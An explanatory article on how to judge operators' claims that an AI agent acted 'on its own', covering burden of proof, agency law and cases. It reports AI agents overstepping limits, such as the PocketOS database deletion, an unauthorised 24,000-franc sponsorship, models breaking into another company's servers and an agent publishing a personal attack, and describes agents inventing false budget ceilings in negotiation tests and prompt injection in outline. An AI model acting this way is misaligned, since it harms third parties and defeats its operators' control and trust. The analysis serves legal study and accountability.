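# "My AI agent did it on its own": how to judge the claim and who should have to prove it

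## What the claim is and why it is hard to check

When an AI agent causes harm, its operator sometimes says that the agent did it on its own, without instructions. This is an autonomy claim. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, code or payments. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it running, configures it and can stop it. When an operator makes an autonomy claim, a judge, a platform moderator or an incident investigator may have to decide whether to believe it and whether it matters.

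*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on civil liability for harm, retells a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had plainly authorised the agent to do something for him, but whether he had authorised the sponsorship is in dispute.

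Companies make the claim too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that models it was testing had broken into another company's servers without human direction. Hannes Cools, a social scientist, objected in O'Brien's *Unprecedented* (2026) that this wording let the company off too lightly, because people had decided to switch off safeguards. In a post that appears in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS cybersecurity institute asked whether "we didn't tell the AI to do that" settles liability. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, asks the same question about everyone in the chain, from the developer to the user.

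People had little reason to make this claim about chatbots, because someone who asks a chatbot for a draft email reads it and decides whether to send it. In Yao's example, someone who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference may hear nothing more until the agent has compared airlines, entered the card details and bought the ticket. The time between an instruction and the resulting action has also grown. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes agents that work on tasks for days or weeks and spend most of that time waiting for people and other systems.

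Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for one product, the coding agent Claude Code. The median stretch of unattended work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving any step in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may still have been watching when they weren't approving steps. The figures are almost a year old and mainly cover programmers.

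Consumer products have since moved the same way. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents, available to subscribers for $20 a month, that each run on their own cloud computer and keep working between chats. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that they will soon have their own email addresses, though the subscriber still approves every purchase. OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they will "find ways to help before you ask". Such a product normally acts without a specific instruction, so the lack of one can hardly excuse anything by itself.

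### How an agent works

Every agent starts from a goal, which a person usually states in ordinary language and often vaguely. The AI model processes the goal and any other input the software provides, then produces text that names a next step. Surrounding code, which engineers call scaffolding, turns that text into a call to a tool such as a browser, a mailbox or a bank account, because the model cannot send or buy anything directly. The code then feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or something stops it.

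In Prakash's running example, an agent that keeps a factory supplied with spare parts collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the manager's approval is a human act in the middle of the process. Another operator could let the same agent order without asking, in which case no human would approve the purchase.

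The remaining parts are easiest to see in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. It can read email, manage calendars and run commands on the computer. Li reports in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that OpenClaw collected 80,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within days in late January 2026, and more than 260,000 by March.

The model behind such an agent keeps no memory of earlier sessions, so OpenClaw has the agent keep dated notes in ordinary files. The standing instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* describe these files as the agent's continuity. A note the agent writes on Monday can therefore affect what it does on Thursday.

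A configuration file holds standing text about an agent's role, character and permissions, which the agent reads at each session. OpenClaw has several, covering operating instructions, persona and boundaries, notes on tools, and facts about the user. The software inserts their contents at the first turn of every new session, so a sentence an operator writes there once in March will still be among the agent's instructions in June. OpenClaw trims large files before passing them to the model, so someone who reads the files later may see text that the model never received.

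Agents also start work without anyone typing. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that setup in the current version creates a job that runs the agent every 30 minutes, unless the model's provider sets another interval. The job includes a prompt and a private note, which the agent can rewrite during a run. An agent that seems to act unprompted at four in the morning may be responding to a prompt its operator scheduled weeks earlier.

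The activity log is a timestamped record of what the agent received and produced. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that it include every input and output: standing instructions, typed prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results, with a separate record for each component. The outside material matters because of prompt injection, in which a third party plants text that the agent reads and follows as an instruction. A complete log can show whether the words that triggered a harmful act came from the operator, a third party, or a note the agent had left for itself.

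### Who stands behind it

The operator controls most of what matters when someone later checks the claim: the agent's configuration, its accounts and permissions, its schedule, and whether a person has to approve each step. When the agent runs on the operator's own machine, the operator usually also holds the record of what it did. OpenClaw, for example, saves its session transcripts in a folder under the operator's home directory.

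The developer built the model or the agent software, which often come from different organisations. Developers control training and default settings, but how much they can see depends on where the agent runs. OpenAI hosts the computers on which Dots work, so it is well placed to know what a Dot did. A company that only sells access to a model sees much less. Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate requests from a customer's software into one session, and it cannot observe whether a person later reviewed the agent's output. The maker of the model may therefore not know whether a given act was autonomous.

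The user is the person who makes requests of the agent. The user of a personal agent is normally also its operator, but a customer-service bot is operated by a company and used by its customers. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II* summarises a case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost. A customer in that position sees only one side of the conversation and can't see how the bot is configured.

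The platform is the site or service where the agent acts. Its moderators can see what an account posted and when, and they can suspend the account, but they ordinarily can't see any prompts. If an agent publishes an abusive post, such as the one attacking a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib in February 2026, moderators can quickly identify the account but may still not know who, if anyone, asked for the post.

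### What it means to have to prove something

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider the point at all. An operator who bears it must offer some evidence that the agent acted alone, such as testimony or an extract from the log. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

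The standard of proof determines how convinced the decision-maker must be. In ordinary civil cases, a claim must be more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities or, in American courts, the preponderance of the evidence. Clear and convincing evidence, a stricter and mainly American standard that many states apply to allegations of fraud, requires a high probability. Criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts attach no percentage to the two higher standards. The difference in standards is one reason the experts eNCA consulted about the July intrusion saw better prospects for a civil case than for a prosecution.

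The outcome can depend on who has to prove the claim and to what standard. Suppose that autonomy is a defence, and that a judge who has heard all the evidence thinks it 60 per cent likely that nobody instructed the agent. An operator who must prove the claim on the balance of probabilities wins. If the law demands clear and convincing evidence, the same operator probably loses. If the victim must instead prove that the operator gave the instruction, the victim loses under either standard, because the judge thinks that only 40 per cent likely. If there is no log, the judge may have only the operator's word and the victim's suspicion, with no good reason to prefer either. Whoever bears the burden of persuasion then loses.

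A rebuttable presumption is a fact that the decision-maker takes as true once a party has shown some other fact, unless the other side disproves it. In the textbook example, once the sender of a letter shows that it was correctly addressed and posted, the court presumes that it arrived unless the addressee shows otherwise. A rule for agents might presume that the operator authorised any message that came from the operator's account. Presumptions differ in strength. Under Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers most presumptions in federal civil cases, the other side only has to produce contrary evidence, and the burden of persuasion does not shift. Other presumptions also shift the burden of persuasion to the other side.

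### The operator holds the evidence

The victim of an agent usually has little evidence beyond the harmful act itself, such as an email they received or money missing from their account. The operator has the configuration files, the schedule, the transcripts and a memory of what they asked for, but also has the most to lose if any of these shows that they told the agent to do it. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers and the businesses that deploy agents hold information that other people lack and have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

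A case study by Ezell and colleagues shows how little an outsider can establish. Researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data, and Microsoft fixed it. The public notices described what had happened, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from them whether Copilot had failed to tell planted commands from genuine requests or had told them apart and complied anyway. They would have needed the logs, the reasoning traces and the system documentation, even though the cause was known in outline and nobody contested it. In other cases, even the operator's identity can be unknown. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion into its systems before it knew that OpenAI's models were behind it. Alabama's attorney general used a subpoena to get more information, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input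 from humans*.

The claim is also hard to check because "nobody told it to" is a negative. Only a complete record can support it, since the instruction could be in a chat, a configuration file or the note attached to a scheduled job. A selection of records from the operator shows very little, and may mislead even if nobody has altered it. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* explains that in an earlier version of the software, the chat window hid the scheduled prompts that woke the agent, although the underlying transcript could still contain them. A genuine screenshot of that window would make an agent that was answering a prompt look as if it had started on its own.

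An operator can make the claim in good faith and still be wrong, because they forgot what they wrote in a configuration file or never read the log. Sometimes the claim is true, but the operator still needs the same complete record to be believed. General statistics are a poor substitute for that record. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, but a model made those classifications, and an average across many customers is weak evidence about a single payment.

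Yao makes the interaction log the primary evidence because what a user meant by a loosely worded request is notoriously hard to prove, and researchers cannot yet read a model's internal workings well enough for a court to rely on them. This choice seems right, but it makes the case depend on a record that one of the parties may have kept or failed to keep.

An operator who says an agent acted "on its own" could mean several different things, so it saves effort to establish first what the operator is claiming and then whether the claim would change the outcome if it were true. The law might hold the operator responsible either way, by analogy with employers or with firms whose trading programs malfunction, or because a statute or an earlier ruling has already settled the point. If the claim does matter, the next steps are to decide who must prove it and to what standard, and then to search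 the records for an instruction. Platforms and incident investigators face much the same questions with different powers. Rule-makers must also consider how each allocation of the burden of proof would affect what operators do, including whether they would keep a log at all. The demand to preserve records has to go out on the first day, before these questions are answered, because agents rewrite their own notes and companies delete old logs on a timetable.

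## Pin down what the operator is claiming

People say "it acted on its own" about very different events. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task in one paragraph and an "autonomous decision" in the next. If the agent misinterpreted a task, somebody had set that task and its wording matters, but an investigator who accepts "autonomous decision" as the explanation may never ask to see it.

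Accusers also say that agents act on their own. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other advocacy groups joined, makes claims against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over agents "acting without human control". The plaintiffs are complaining about that lack of control, so a company that uses it as a defense may be conceding their case.

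The table separates seven things the statement can cover. Its last column lists choices the operator still made even if the claim is true. Whether anyone is liable for those choices depends on the legal rule.

| What happened, on this version | Fact that would confirm it | Fact that would refute it | What the operator still answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one gave any instruction | A complete record contains no goal, standing text or scheduled prompt that leads to the act | Any one of these turns up | Starting the agent and giving it the access it used |
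| The agent chose an unapproved means to an approved end | The log connects the operator's goal to the act, and nobody approved the act | The operator named or approved that step | The goal, the breadth of the permissions, the lack of a check before the step |
| It broke an express prohibition | A rule that plainly covers the act reached the model beforehand | The operator added the rule later or had lifted it, or the rule covers something else | Relying on a written rule while leaving the agent able to break it |
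| It misread an ambiguous request | The words fairly bear two meanings, and the agent acted on the unintended one | The words bear one meaning, or the operator saw the agent's reading and let it go on | The wording, and any failure to check a costly step |
| A third party hijacked it by prompt injection | The agent read planted text before the act, and the act follows that text | The agent had begun the act before reading the text, or the operator planted it | Letting an agent with powerful access read untrusted material |
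| It rewrote its own configuration | The file's history shows the agent making the change, and the act depends on the change | A person made or requested the edit, or the old text would have led to the same act | Letting the agent edit the file, and not reading the edits |
| A human acted and blamed the agent | Login or device records show a person doing it, or a prompt dictates it | The log holds a matching tool call that no person dictated | The act itself, and the false account of it |

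An operator can rarely say truthfully that no one gave the agent instructions, because an agent needs a goal to do anything. According to Yao, the operator of the agent that wrote a blog post attacking the matplotlib maintainer had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose code changes, respond to activity on GitHub and blog about its work. The operator then reportedly prompted it very little and did not read the post before it was published. Those facts support the narrower claim that nobody asked for that post.

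It also matters whose instructions the operator means. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) distinguishes the developer's built-in instructions, the access and limits set by the company that deploys the agent, and the user's request. In his example, a user asks for a draft reply to a complaint, the company has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set the agent to send without asking. If the agent then discloses private information, the user, the company and the developer can each say they never told it to.

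In many cases, the operator is claiming that the agent used a means they hadn't approved. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross also describes an agent that was instructed to work only in a test copy but deleted about 48,000 project files in September because it mistook where the copy ended. That operator could fairly say that the agent broke an explicit limit, but could hardly call the request ambiguous, since the agent's mistake was about the folders and it had not misread the instructions.

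Requests are more often incomplete than ambiguous. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains how the law handles the gaps when the agent is a person. Besides what the principal (the person the agent acts for) expressly says, the agent has implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to need. Someone told to send a document overnight for up to $100 may pick a $95 courier over a $75 one. If they spend $150, a court may make them pay the extra $50. The comparison with human agents helps in deciding what a loosely worded request to an AI agent covered. It fails when the AI agent overspends, because software has no money and someone else has to pay the $50.

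Claims of prompt injection and of self-rewriting both depend on the order of events. A malicious web page is weak evidence of injection if the agent opened it after making the payment. When an agent has rewritten its configuration, the reason also matters. If the operator had told it to improve its own instructions, the agent was following an order when it made the edit, even if the result was surprising.

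The other side will normally argue that a human did it, and this is worth ruling out early because it would end the inquiry if true. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. Brinsa, who reports the remark, points out that no rule or court decision supports it, and a generalisation made at a conference cannot settle a particular case. Waqas (2026), in *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform*, reports that an engineer at the hosting company Railway admitted testing agents on a competitor, Primcloud, whose founder says they looked for customer secrets. The admission settles part of that case by identifying who ran the agents, but the engineer might still dispute having asked for everything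 they did.

Several of these claims can be true together, but some exclude each other. For example, an operator who says the agent misread a request has conceded that there was a request. It therefore helps to get the operator's version in writing before they learn what the other side's records contain. If the operator first says "nobody told it anything" and then, after a prompt is found, says "it misunderstood me", a decision-maker may give the later version less weight.

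### Yao's four questions

Yao proposes a way to sort cases from the log. Courts should classify the particular step that did the harm, not the incident as a whole, by asking:

1. Does the record contain a goal that a human set?
2. Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as a means to an end in the ordinary sense?
3. Did the step fall within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
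4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's ordinary environment.

If a chain leads from a human goal to a step that nobody authorised, the agent chose its own means of pursuing the operator's goal. If there is no such chain, or the agent pursued a new final aim that no human had the chance to accept, Yao calls it autonomous drift. Yao treats the first case like the work of an independent contractor and the second like an employee's private errand. Crossing a high-risk boundary creates a duty to ask for confirmation, but does not by itself turn a bad choice of means into drift.

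Classifying each step separately allows one incident to contain both. In the matplotlib case, Yao treats the original delegation as an ordinary open-ended task and writing the personal attack as a move towards drift. Publishing the attack without review again raises the question of confirmation.

The rule has two gaps. It doesn't separate what an agent was able to do from what the operator meant it to do. These can differ, so it is safer to record them separately. The rule also doesn't account for where the text that prompted a step came from. An act prompted by planted text can't be traced to the operator's goal, so the rule would class it as drift even though a stranger had in effect given the order. Anyone using the four questions should therefore check for injected text and self-edited files first.

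### The Davos sponsorship

Heyneman's case is fairly easy to classify. He wanted a speaking slot or meetings, and the agent pursued that goal by finding people connected with the event and texting them. Sponsorship is a familiar way to get on to a conference programme, so the agent's commitment can be traced to his goal. Yao accordingly treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means.

The permissions are less clear. The agent evidently had permission to send messages, which was all it needed to promise the 24,000 francs. A spending limit on a payment card would not have caught this, because the agent made no payment. The commitment affected a third party and could have legal consequences, but nobody confirmed it because Heyneman was asleep. Yao concludes that a general request for access or meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment, and that the developer or the tool's supplier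 may be liable if the tool let the agent agree to such terms without a cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would be responsible for the sponsorship if he had controlled or knowingly approved how the agent went about it.

What he wrote to the agent could still change this. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times story, says the agent went against his original instructions. Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions (*AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*). If he wrote "don't spend anything", the agent broke a prohibition. If he asked for a slot at almost any price and also asked the agent to keep costs down, Lee's explanation fits better. Each man has an interest in his own version, and neither report prints the message, which is the first document a court would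 want.

### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane gave PocketOS's side the day after the deletion, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used to test changes, when it encountered a credential that did not match. Crane writes that it decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. The volume held the live database.

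The agent apparently meant the deletion to serve a human goal, though the connection is much weaker than in the Davos case. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the agent took deletion for "a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated". A foolish step can still be meant to serve the goal, so this was probably a badly chosen step rather than drift. Showing that the agent was still working on the task would require the log from the minutes before the deletion.

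The agent's permissions allowed it to delete the volume, though nobody had meant them to. It used an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. Crane says he had no idea the token could delete a database. Abdelwahab says it carried the widest access Railway offers, and concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

The deletion was also high-risk, and nobody confirmed it. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway later restored the data, within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane. The recovery reduces the loss but should not affect the classification, since neither the operator nor the agent could count on it when the deletion went through.

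The main difference between PocketOS and Davos is that Crane can point to written rules. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule that forbade destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user requested them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent stretched the rule to cover what it had done. Crane says the quotation is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his project's own rules, so a broader rule may well have existed, but only the configuration from that Friday would prove it. The agent's "confession" doesn't prove it, because a model produces such text on request, after the event. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude wrote Baude a similar apology for its "carelessness".

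Railway agrees that nobody told the agent to delete anything, but its agreement adds little because a hosting company sees the deletion request and not the prompts behind it. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, while Railway's chief executive told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token was responsible. PocketOS was the main victim, but the AI Incident Database lists it as the deployer, and to the rental firms it was the operator. Even if the rental firms accept all of Crane's account, they can still ask why the agent had access to that token.

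### "Do whatever it takes" and switched-off approvals

Suppose Heyneman had told the agent to do whatever it took to get him a slot. The goal and the chain would be the same, but he would find it harder to say that the sponsorship was unauthorised. He could still argue that the phrase refers to effort, not price, and that nobody would reasonably read it as permission to commit the founder of a tiny startup to paying $31,000. Yao would treat knowingly giving an agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments as possible comparative negligence, under which a court reduces what the user can recover in proportion to the user's share of the fault. The phrase would not authorise crime, because a principal's authority never overrides the law, as Riedl and Desai note. Operators may also choose loose wording so that they can disown the result, a possibility that experiments on delegation have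 examined.

The same words would have weakened the claim more at PocketOS. An agent with a standing rule against destructive acts and a new order to do whatever it takes has conflicting instructions. Crane could not have simply said that the agent broke a prohibition, and would have had to argue that the specific rule should have prevailed over the general order.

If an operator switches off approvals, the claim that the agent chose a step itself may still be true, because the step is no more closely connected to the goal than before and nobody approved it. But the operator is the one who removed the confirmation. Yao treats the switch as an event in the log, a "user-authorized relaxation of control", which can increase the user's share of the fault or help a developer argue that the user accepted the risk. For that, the choice must have been informed, specific and proportionate to the danger.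 A user who lets an agent send replies unsupervised has not agreed to let it invent defamatory claims about a stranger.

This seems right between operator and developer, but it doesn't weaken the claim of an injured outsider, such as a rental firm's customer, who never agreed to the setting. The setting alone doesn't show bad faith either, since many experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approving each step. The useful details are who changed the setting, when, and what warning the software displayed. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had Cursor set to ask before running commands. When he complains that there was "no confirmation step", he means Railway's system, and he told Leib, "I thought we were protected." If someone at PocketOS had switched off Cursor's approvals, the agent would still have chosen the deletion, but the company would share responsibility because nobody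 could stop it.

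## Compare the operator with an employer

If a human employee of PocketOS had deleted the rental firms' bookings, the company could not have escaped liability just by proving that nobody told the employee to do it. Under respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Employers rarely order their staff to be careless, so the rule would seldom help victims if they had to prove an instruction. An operator who says an AI agent acted on its own is relying on a fact that would not normally excuse an employer, and needs to explain why software should be different.

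The rule for employers may not fit AI agents, because courts developed it for people. The usual American reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow but don't have to. Under the Restatement, only a human being, an organisation or another entity with legal capacity can be an agent. An official comment classes computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. Scholars still compare AI agents to employees, because an AI agent takes a task in ordinary words and chooses how to do it, as an employee does.

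### The rule for human employees

A victim who sues an employer must first show that the person who caused the harm was an employee. Under the control test, an employee is someone whose employer controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of their work. An independent contractor, such as a plumber, agrees to produce a result and chooses the methods, and the customer generally isn't liable for the plumber's negligence. Courts also consider how skilled the work is, how long the relationship lasts, and what kind of relationship the parties believe they have. Under the Restatement, an employer is also liable for an employee who works for free.

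The victim must then show that the employee committed a wrong, such as negligence. If a delivery driver was careful but hit a child who ran into the road, the employer is not liable.

The parties usually argue most about whether the employee committed the wrong within the scope of employment. Employees act within that scope when they do assigned work or something else subject to the employer's control, but not when they pursue an independent course of conduct without intending to serve any purpose of the employer.

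The classic case is *Joel v Morison*, decided in England in 1834. A cart driven by Morison's servant knocked Joel down in the City of London and broke his leg. Morison argued that his business that day was elsewhere and that the cart had no reason to be in the City. The judge, Baron Parke, told the jury that Morison would be liable if the servant had made a detour to see a friend while on his master's business, but not if he was "on a frolic of his own". The jury awarded Joel £30. Lawyers still use both words. An employer remains liable for a detour, which is a minor deviation from the job, but not for a frolic, which is a complete departure from it.

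An act can be within the scope of employment even if the employer prohibited it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the company had ordered its drivers in writing not to race or obstruct other omnibuses. One driver pulled across the path of a rival's omnibus and overturned it, and the company was still liable because he was doing his job, though in a forbidden way. Most prohibitions only regulate how someone does the work, but some limit the job itself, so a conductor who drives the bus against orders may be acting outside the scope of employment.

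This makes Crane's written rules look less useful. A rule against destructive commands governs how a coding agent works. It supports his account that nobody wanted the deletion, but it would not have excused PocketOS if a human programmer had broken it. The agent that deleted 48,000 project files after mistaking where its test copy ended is in much the same position as Morison's servant, who was in the wrong place but may well have been on his master's business.

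### Liability without an order

Employers and other principals can also be liable on grounds that don't depend on the scope of employment.

Apparent authority protects people who deal with an agent. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent is authorized to act for the principal, and the belief can be traced to something the principal did. The agent's own assurances are not enough. A private limit on the agent's powers does not help the principal if the third party had no way of knowing about it. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) applies this to companies that present chatbots and automated purchasing systems as competent representatives. It argues that if a customer reasonably relies on one, the company should not be able to withdraw because "the AI went too far".

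The Swiss businessman in the Davos case would have to identify something Heyneman himself did, such as letting the agent write in his name, and show that it was reasonable to treat a message from that source as a commitment of 24,000 francs. It seems doubtful that he could show this if he knew he was dealing with software, though he would have a better chance if he thought he was dealing with Heyneman. The answer would not depend on whether Heyneman had told the agent to agree to a sponsorship.

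A principal ratifies an act by approving it afterwards, knowing the material facts. This approval has the same effect as advance permission, and accepting the act's benefits can count as approval. Heyneman said he could not pay for the sponsorship, which is the opposite of ratifying it. The smaller sum he later paid to attend looks more like a separate bargain. If he had displayed his company's logo as a sponsor, his case would have been much weaker. An operator who reads an agent's abusive post and decides to leave it up similarly risks ratifying it.

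An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness. The Restatement covers negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" an agent. For an operator, this could mean choosing an unsuitable model, giving it an access token without checking what the token allows, or continuing to run it after it has made the same mistake. An operator can't defeat such a claim by showing that it gave no instruction, and its failure to tell the agent what it must not do may be part of the negligence.

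### Whether software can commit a wrong

Software owes no legal duties, so strictly speaking it cannot commit a wrong for which an operator could be held liable. O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, which would fill this gap but significantly change the law. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, avoids the problem by making the human principal directly liable rather than liable on the agent's behalf. This makes no difference to the victim, but it can matter to the operator, because an insurance policy that covers liability for other people's wrongs may not cover the operator's own.

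A court that takes this route still needs a way to decide whether the agent behaved badly. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that many legal rules depend on what someone intended. If software has no intentions, applying those rules literally could give immunity to the people who use it. They say the law can deal with this by ascribing an intention to the actor, or by ignoring intention and applying an objective standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. In their view, nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human agent with an AI agent.

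For accidents, the objective standard works well. A court can ask whether a careful programmer, given the PocketOS agent's task and the same information, would have deleted a storage volume without checking what it held, and it doesn't need to know what went on inside the model. But the choice of comparison matters. Human agents must show the care normal for agents in similar circumstances, taking into account any special skills. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that a similar rule for software would hold specialised agents to a higher standard than general-purpose ones doing the same work. Well-resourced developers might then stop building specialised agents and leave them to less careful companies. Comparing every agent with a competent human in the same job would avoid most of that problem.

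Fraud and other wrongs that require intent are harder. Gervais and Nay argue that courts have always inferred intent from conduct and have long attributed it to corporations, which have no minds. They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional:

- how far the system chose its own actions beyond what a human had directed
- whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles
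- whether its design encouraged people to trust or rely on it
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- whether it operated in a high-risk field or among vulnerable people

Gervais and Nay had two AI agents negotiate a software licence 100 times to test whether current agents behave in ways that courts would associate with intent. One agent had instructions to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue. The agents regularly invented budget ceilings and cost constraints, although their instructions did not mention such tactics. In fifty other trials with successive obstacles, the agents never switched goals. An AI coding agent built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation, and the settings were artificial, so the results don't show how often agents lie for real customers. They do make it plausible that an operator is being truthful when he says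 nobody told the agent to lie. But a human agent's lie would normally bind the principal anyway if it fell within the agent's authority.

The factors are a proposal and, as Lee and colleagues note, not elements of a recognised legal test. They also mix evidence of something like a purpose (persistence in the face of obstacles) with reasons to hold somebody responsible whether or not there was a purpose (opacity and a risky setting). A court that counted those reasons as evidence of intent could find fraud in an unexplained malfunction. Gervais and Nay accept that conduct may count as intentional for a damages claim but not for a criminal conviction. The factors seem safest to use in disputes over who should bear a loss.

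### Whether an AI agent can go on a frolic

Lior argues that the exception for independent conduct never applies to an AI agent because, unlike a human servant, it has no private life and is in someone's service whenever it is switched on. The principal would therefore be strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, for whatever the agent does. Lior sees the typical danger as "excessive loyalty", in which an agent takes bizarre or extreme measures to complete its task. The PocketOS deletion fits this description, since the agent was apparently trying to get past a credential problem.

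The same reasoning applies to deliberate wrongs. An employer can often avoid liability for an employee's deliberate attack by showing that the motive was personal. If a human contributor to matplotlib had attacked the maintainer out of wounded pride, for example, the contributor's employer might have avoided liability. Lior would deny that defense to the operator of an AI agent, because the agent has no pride or other private interest and acts only to advance its principal's aims.

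Yao reaches the opposite result for autonomous drift, or a "computational frolic", where nothing connects the harmful act to the user's goal. The user is then not liable at all, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective product because it built a system that could abandon the plan without checking with anyone. His main example, which draws on lawsuits over Character.AI's companion chatbots, is a chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm, although its vulnerable user never asked for anything of the kind.

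That user obviously should not be liable, because he is the victim. His example is of little help in judging an operator whose agent injures a stranger. Yao can argue from the Restatement's wording that an act that serves nobody's purpose does not serve the employer's. But the exception makes sense for people because employees are entitled to a private life for which their employer is not responsible, and because the victim can still sue the employee. Neither reason applies to software running on the operator's account with the operator's passwords.

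Suing the developer instead may also not help the victim. The victim would have to prove a defect, and Gervais and Nay explain that American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, to which strict product liability did not apply. Courts have begun to move away from that view, but a victim can't yet count on a court doing so. If the agent is free software maintained by volunteers, there may be no developer able to pay.

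The idea of drift is better used to divide the loss afterwards. Lior allows an AI agent to have several principals, each liable to the victim for the whole amount. In an example based on a real accident, a security robot runs over a small child at a shopping mall. The mall is a principal because it sent the robot on patrol and could monitor it. If the designer knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software, the designer is also a principal. The two should then share the burden according to their ability to oversee the robot. An operator whose agent drifted could likewise pay the victim and then seek a contribution from the developer.

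Lior's argument goes too far when someone else controls the agent, since a hijacked agent is serving the hijacker. Lior treats a hacker as the temporary principal. Because hackers are hard to find, Lior would next hold the designer or manufacturer liable, reasoning that owners can do little to prevent hacking. That reasoning is less convincing for prompt injection, because an operator who lets an agent with access to a bank account read strangers' emails has created much of the risk and could have removed it by separating the two functions.

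### Employee or independent contractor

Most harmful acts have some connection with the task, so they are not drift. Yao compares the agent in these cases to an independent contractor, so he would generally place liability on the developer or deployer that gave the agent its powers without adequate limits, rather than on the user.

Yao deals separately with cases where an AI gives advice and a human acts on it. In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would judge the lawyers as professionals who should have checked a consultant's work, and would hold the developer partly liable if the software hid the uncertainty of its output. The lawyers could hardly claim that the AI did it, because they filed the brief themselves.

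Together, Yao's rules for contractors and frolics would usually spare an operator from liability if they set a goal and then paid no attention. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their AI programs. Gervais and Nay reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that a principal who delegates discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it. An instruction such as "negotiate the best available terms" therefore makes the principal responsible for more of what the agent does.

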